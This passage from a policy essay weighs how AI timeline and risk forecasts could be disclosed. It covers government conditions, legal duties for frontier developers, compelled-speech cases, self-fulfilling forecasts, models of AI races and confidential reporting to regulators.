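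A completed checklist could also make a guess look like a measurement. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe this problem with estimates of the risk that AI will cause human extinction, in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. Experts put precise numbers on vague fears, which policymakers then interpret as vaguely as before. Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the risk at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would use that label only if the estimate were about a thousand times lower.

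A ten-row disclosure table under a forecast date might well add to readers' misplaced confidence in the forecast, though nobody appears to have tested how readers react to such tables. However, several of the rows would show that the forecast is weak, with entries such as "six months added by judgement" or "backtest: none". Forecasters could also copy the American pollsters' rule that members may not present compliance with their code as proof of competence.

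### Conditions set by publishers, funders and governments

Journals, funders and government departments can require disclosure in return for things authors want. Clinical trial registration spread quickly once leading medical journals refused to publish unregistered trials. Funders can also pay for the time disclosure takes. But few AI forecasters need to publish in a journal, so the argument for making disclosure a condition is strongest when governments set the condition.

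Narayanan and Kapoor's case for disclosure is that a government owes people an explanation when it restricts their freedom, while someone who publishes odds for a horse race does not. If the government based the policy on a probability, the forecaster has to supply that explanation. They give the example of restricting AI models that anyone can download. Companies and researchers who benefit from these models would be worse off, and they could reasonably ask why a speculative risk justifies the restriction.

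A department could therefore decide to cite a forecast in support of a policy only if the forecast met the full checklist. This would not limit what anyone may publish, and it would concentrate the work of disclosure on forecasts that influence policy. A blogger whose post no official uses would not need to complete the checklist.

Such a rule can't control what persuades people. A minister may read a vivid scenario, change their mind about AI and never cite it. The rule could also make officials ignore a useful warning because a busy researcher or a nervous company insider left out half the items. Officials could avoid this by filling in the form themselves and writing "not stated" where they found nothing. Intelligence analysts do something similar when they report a single informant's claims and describe the quality of the source.

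Officials may also want more than disclosure. Sarma and colleagues say that decision-makers neglect forecasts partly because they can't tell from "a 20% chance" of an event whether anything they do would change it. Sarma and colleagues recommend asking how the forecast would differ under different policies. Requiring this would regulate how forecasts are made, and a department that wanted such forecasts would probably have to pay for them.

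### A legal duty for frontier developers

Frontier developers have information that outsiders can't get, such as how far AI is already automating their research. Sarma and colleagues doubt that companies will share such data individually, because each fears competitors and regulators. A law would bind all of them at once. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* lists forecasts among the things companies should share so that outside experts can evaluate their safety claims.

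The burden would fall on few organisations. According to the law firm Akerman, the Illinois law SB 315 reaches perhaps a dozen companies, because it applies only above $500 million in annual revenue and a very high level of training compute. They also already have most of the information. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, starts from a promise that 16 companies made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul to assess risks before and during training, and to share with trusted bodies what they couldn't publish. He lists facts that a company could disclose before it trains a major model, including:

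- the expected start and end dates;
- the amount of computing power;
- a description of the training data;
- the expected level of capability, and whether it will approach a risk threshold.

Belfield argues that writing this down would cost very little compared with the training itself, since the company must plan all of it anyway.

Companies might comply by saying nothing useful. An opinion article, Tech Policy Press' *AI isn't a superintelligence. It's a market in need of disclosure*, says that listed companies "disclose only platitudes", and Anthropic's warning to investors about accelerating research gave no probability. Fixed fields for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles would prevent that kind of vagueness. A company could still give an absurdly wide range, but a regulator could check it against other facts. The computing power, length of training and amount of data on Belfield's list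 should all fit the expected capability. If a company planned to use ten times as much compute as before and forecast almost no improvement, the regulator could ask why.

*Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) proposes that the government, rather than the company, produce the forecasts. An agency or its contractor would run several AI systems with read-only access to each developer's code, training runs and research notes. These systems would estimate the probability of specific disasters over the next 1, 3, 6 and 12 months if research continued as planned, and a high enough probability would trigger a pause. In one sample question, the systems estimate the probability that an AI-assisted incident will kill at least a million people by June 2029 if OpenAI releases a "GPT-7" before June 2028 without stronger biological safeguards. A company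 that deliberately hid evidence from the systems could face criminal charges.

Abaluck's proposal goes well beyond disclosure, because it also specifies who makes the forecast and what the government does with it. It depends on AI systems forecasting well, and Abaluck finds that the best ones match the typical member of the public but not proven superforecasters. Until that changes, Abaluck wants human experts to make forecasts too, and AI systems to demonstrate their accuracy on frequent events such as model releases and test scores.

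### Compelled speech in American courts

In the United States, a law that makes a company publish something can violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Courts are more lenient when the government requires a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what it sells. Such a rule survives if it is reasonably related to a legitimate government interest and isn't too burdensome.

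In August 2026 a federal judge in New York used this lenient test to uphold a state law that requires social media companies to report their policies on topics such as hate speech. According to Mondaq's *S.D.N.Y. Upholds New York’s Social Media Content Moderation Disclosure Law*, the judge contrasted this law with one that made companies disclose their opinions about the policies or their reasons for adopting them, which would fall outside the commercial speech the test covers. A federal appeals court reached the opposite conclusion in 2024 on a nearly identical California law, so the Supreme Court may eventually have to decide.

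The closest case about AI concerns a Californian law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. xAI argues that the law forces it to speak and, according to *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026), that it exposes trade secrets in violation of the Fifth Amendment. In March 2026 a court found that the law probably didn't violate the First Amendment, according to the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), and xAI appealed. Swift (2026) describes the case as the first constitutional challenge to a state AI transparency law to reach an appeals court, and quotes xAI likening its training data to the secret formula for Coca-Cola and the law's supporters likening the summary to an ingredient label. If the judges accept xAI's strictest argument, nearly any disclosure law could be at risk, according to Transformer's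 *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*.

A law requiring companies to disclose forecasts is harder to defend by comparison with ingredient labels than one requiring a list of datasets. The date when a company expects its models to automate AI research is an opinion, and the assumptions behind it are the company's reasons. The New York judge ruled that the lenient legal test covers neither opinions nor reasons. No court appears to have ruled on a compelled AI forecast, but lawmakers could reduce the legal risk by asking for facts about the forecast, such as whether the company has made one and which test it used. They could also require companies to give the regulator forecasts they have already written, or impose duties only on companies that choose to publish a forecast, as securities law does with opinions.

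A law that covered independent forecasters would be even more vulnerable, because a blog post about AGI usually isn't selling anything and so isn't commercial speech. This is a strong reason for American lawmakers to limit any legal duty to developers. The problem is much smaller in Europe, where companies accepted the EU's timeline clause by signing a voluntary code.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

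A disclosure standard treats a forecast as a claim that later events will prove right or wrong, but forecasts can also change those events. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, which began as an observation about progress in computer chips. The semiconductor industry later built its official plans around it, so manufacturers, investors and governments all prepared for the same curve. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company knew it would fall behind if it dropped off the curve.

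Forecasts of early AGI may have a similar effect by attracting money and talented staff, and forecasts of late AGI may reduce investment. A forecast can also prompt actions that make it wrong. Suppose a forecaster gives a median of 2029, governments respond by slowing development, and AGI arrives in 2033. Readers will conclude that the forecast was four years off, unless the forecaster had stated that it assumed no deliberate slowdown.

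Disclosure might slightly strengthen the self-fulfilling effect of forecasts, because a forecast that names a test and a score gives developers a target. Companies could plan around Moore's law because it concerned something they could measure. "AGI 2027" may excite investors, but engineers can't work towards it without a definition. Sarma and colleagues also warn that a benchmark stops measuring progress well once developers optimise for it. This drawback is real but probably small, since developers already compete for high scores on public tests.

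### Would publishing short timelines speed up a race?

Some fear that forecasts of early AGI will persuade companies and governments that they are in a race and lead them to neglect safety. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind a rival. Whether disclosure would make such a race more dangerous depends on what the racers learn from the disclosures.

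*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, which is its capability minus its safety, builds the AI, so choosing less safety helps a team win. The winner's safety level is also the probability that the AI works as intended, and otherwise there is a disaster. Each team's "enmity" ranges from 0, where it doesn't care who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

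For two teams, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, capability from 0 to 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 0.5, capability from 0 to 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In both rows, teams are safest when they know nothing about capabilities, including their own. When both teams know their own and each other's capabilities, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity. In the first row, a leader who is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3 and has a 70% chance of causing a disaster. If the lead is tiny, the leader takes almost no precautions.

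Developers sell their models and publish test scores, so complete ignorance isn't a realistic option. The choice is between teams knowing only their own capability and knowing everyone's, and the table shows that either can be safer. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) studied this choice in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, using a model in which luck also affects who wins. The better-placed state's chance of winning depends on how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.5 gives it a 62% chance when decisiveness is 1 and a 99% chance when decisiveness is 10. States compete less when they learn they are far apart, but cut corners when they learn they are close. On balance, knowing everyone's capability makes the race safer unless leads are highly decisive.

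That result assumes that states which find themselves far behind will ease off, but real people may not. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants repeatedly chose between safe development and a faster, riskier kind, and falling behind pushed them towards the riskier choice. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further one, so nobody knew how much time was left to catch up. An experimental game is a rough guide to how companies behave, but this one gives reason to doubt that a laggard who learns how far behind it is will ease off.

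Secrecy can also drive a race. Emery-Xu and colleagues recall that the United States built the atomic bomb without knowing how much progress Germany had made, and that Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail.

These models concern what racers know about each other, so they apply to some forecasts much more than others. If a company forecasts that it will automate its research by next March, its rivals learn how far ahead it is, and Belfield notes that competitors might change their plans to beat a published date. Companies can't learn their rivals' position from an academic survey that puts human-level AI in 2047, though an earlier date might make the prize seem closer. The danger of racing is therefore mainly an objection to making developers publish their forecasts, and it hardly applies to asking independent forecasters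 to explain theirs.

### Telling a regulator instead of the public

Confidential reporting would answer much of this objection, and much of the worry about commercial secrets. Companies that sign the EU's code already have to send the AI Office timeline estimates that the public may never see, and California receives private summaries of risk assessments. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include leading developers, has worked out a finer division for tests of whether AI could help people make biological weapons. Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sorts the information into three tiers. It doesn't cover forecasts, but the same division would suit them:

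| Tier | Biological tests | A possible equivalent for a developer's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Research question, general methods, main findings, limitations | Target, range of dates, main assumptions, who has checked the forecast |
| Trusted networks, such as government agencies and other developers | Detailed methods and analysis | Training schedule, and the internal data behind the estimate, for government agencies only |
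| Private, for those who need to act | Ways to exploit a specific model, training data | Unreleased models' weaknesses |

The middle row needs to change for forecasts because the trusted networks for biological tests can include rival developers. Rivals would like to know each other's training schedules, and sharing these privately could break competition law. Belfield thinks that giving a schedule to a government or making it public should not break that law.

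The brief also cites some experts who argue that a developer should disclose more when it claims that a model can't do something dangerous, because outsiders need to check the claim and the details are less likely to help an attacker. The same rule would work well for forecasts. A company that predicts no dangerous capabilities before 2030 should have to publish more of its reasoning than one that expects them next spring. Companies also have more commercial reason to make the reassuring forecast.

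Confidential disclosure, however, leaves the public uninformed. The Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024), by a policy analyst and a former OpenAI researcher, warns that only the companies and a few senior officials might know about systems of world-changing capability, and argues that this would be incompatible with republican government. It suggests that companies tell the public when they first reach a major new capability but not how they did it, and that a government institute could make the announcement without naming the company. People would often guess which company it was, since there are only about a dozen frontier developers. The institute could also publish forecasts without naming companies, and giving only the range of all the companies' dates would hide each one better.

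Another compromise is to let an independent reviewer see the secret parts and comment on them in public, as *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* proposes for reports on a company's risks. METR's assessment of Anthropic worked in roughly this way. At the other extreme, *AI 2040 transparency plan* calls for "total research transparency", in which the public could immediately see almost every algorithm, experiment and training run. The main justification is that governments and companies would make better decisions, and a second is that they would find it harder to abuse their power. Nobody would then need a rule about companies' forecasts, since anyone could make their own from the same data. But companies would lose most of their secrets, and the proposal is part of a much larger plan for controlling AI development.

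A regulator that receives secret forecasts has to check them against later events itself, because the public can't. A forecast should need much less protection than a model's weights, since a leaked forecast would embarrass a company but wouldn't let anyone copy its technology.

### Should weak but open models guide decisions?

Full disclosure lets readers see how weak a forecast is, but they still have to decide whether to use it. titotal's answer for AI 2027 was that people shouldn't base serious decisions on a poor model and should choose plans that would work under extreme uncertainty. Narayanan and Kapoor use a more general argument to reach a similar conclusion about AI and extinction.

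Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say there are three ways to justify a probability. A forecaster can count similar past events, as car insurers do, but no past event resembles extinction by AI. A forecaster can calculate from a reliable theory, as astronomers can for asteroid impacts, but there is no such theory of AI. That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In a 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero, even after months of trying to persuade each other.

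A good track record doesn't help either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1% and so would greatly exaggerate the probability of very rare dangers. With a common scoring rule, it would take about 100 million forecasts to show reliably that the other was better. Past scores therefore couldn't show whether a 1% estimate of extinction should have been one in a million.

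Narayanan and Kapoor praise the tournament as a good example of transparency, so they think a forecast can disclose everything and still be unfit for policy. They want forecasters to keep publishing, but with a clear explanation of the process and evidence behind each forecast, so that policymakers can judge whether the justification is good enough. They treat forecasts of milestones differently from forecasts of extinction, because someone who has predicted past milestones well will probably predict others well. With milestones, they object to the definitions. Metaculus forecasters gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the number but thought it meant little for policy, because the question defined parity by exams in mathematics, physics and computer science.

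A reader who commented on the essay fairly objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident, as Narayanan and Kapoor are, that restricting AI is unnecessary. Calling a risk "negligible" is also an estimate, but it gives no number for others to criticise. People who ignore a weak forecasting model are usually still forecasting, on the unstated assumption that the next decade will resemble the last. If the model is open, others can at least find its mistakes, as critics of AI 2027 did.

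There may be no plan that works in every future. Someone who expects AGI in three years should try to influence the officials already in office, while someone who expects it in 30 might do better to spend a decade becoming an expert. Each plan is poor if the other date is right. *Enough about AI timelines* argues that a plan which depends on every small change in the forecasts is probably too fragile to be worth pursuing. That is persuasive for a shift from 2029 to 2030, but not for one from 2030 to 2060. So a rough model can be good enough for choosing between broad strategies but useless for setting a deadline, and readers can judge which uses it suits only if the author publishes the range of dates it gives.

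### What the disagreement turns on

Much of this disagreement comes from people having different kinds of forecast in mind. People who favor voluntary norms may be thinking of a hobbyist's prediction of next year's AI test scores. Its readers are mostly enthusiasts, the evidence is public, and anyone will be able to check within a year whether it was right. Scoring the prediction against the results will provide most of the accountability needed, and a legal duty to disclose would be absurd.

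The best case for making disclosure a condition of government use is a forecast that shapes policy, such as a think tank's date for AGI that a ministry uses to restrict AI or rewrite its budget. Most of the evidence is still public, but the people harmed by a mistake never chose to trust the forecast, and the outcome won't be known until long after the decision. The case is even stronger for a probability of extinction, which nobody will ever be able to score. Disclosure can show officials that such an estimate rests on judgement, but they would still have to decide whose judgement to trust.

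A developer's forecast of its own models depends on data that outsiders can't see, and the public will live with the consequences whether or not they have read it. It also resolves within months or a few years, so a regulator could learn quickly whether a company's estimates are honest. These facts favour a legal duty to disclose, but they don't settle who should see the forecast. People who mainly fear a race or the loss of trade secrets will want it to go only to a regulator, while those who mainly fear that a few companies and officials will decide everyone's future will want it published. Evidence about forecasting won't settle that disagreement, because it is about whom to trust with power.
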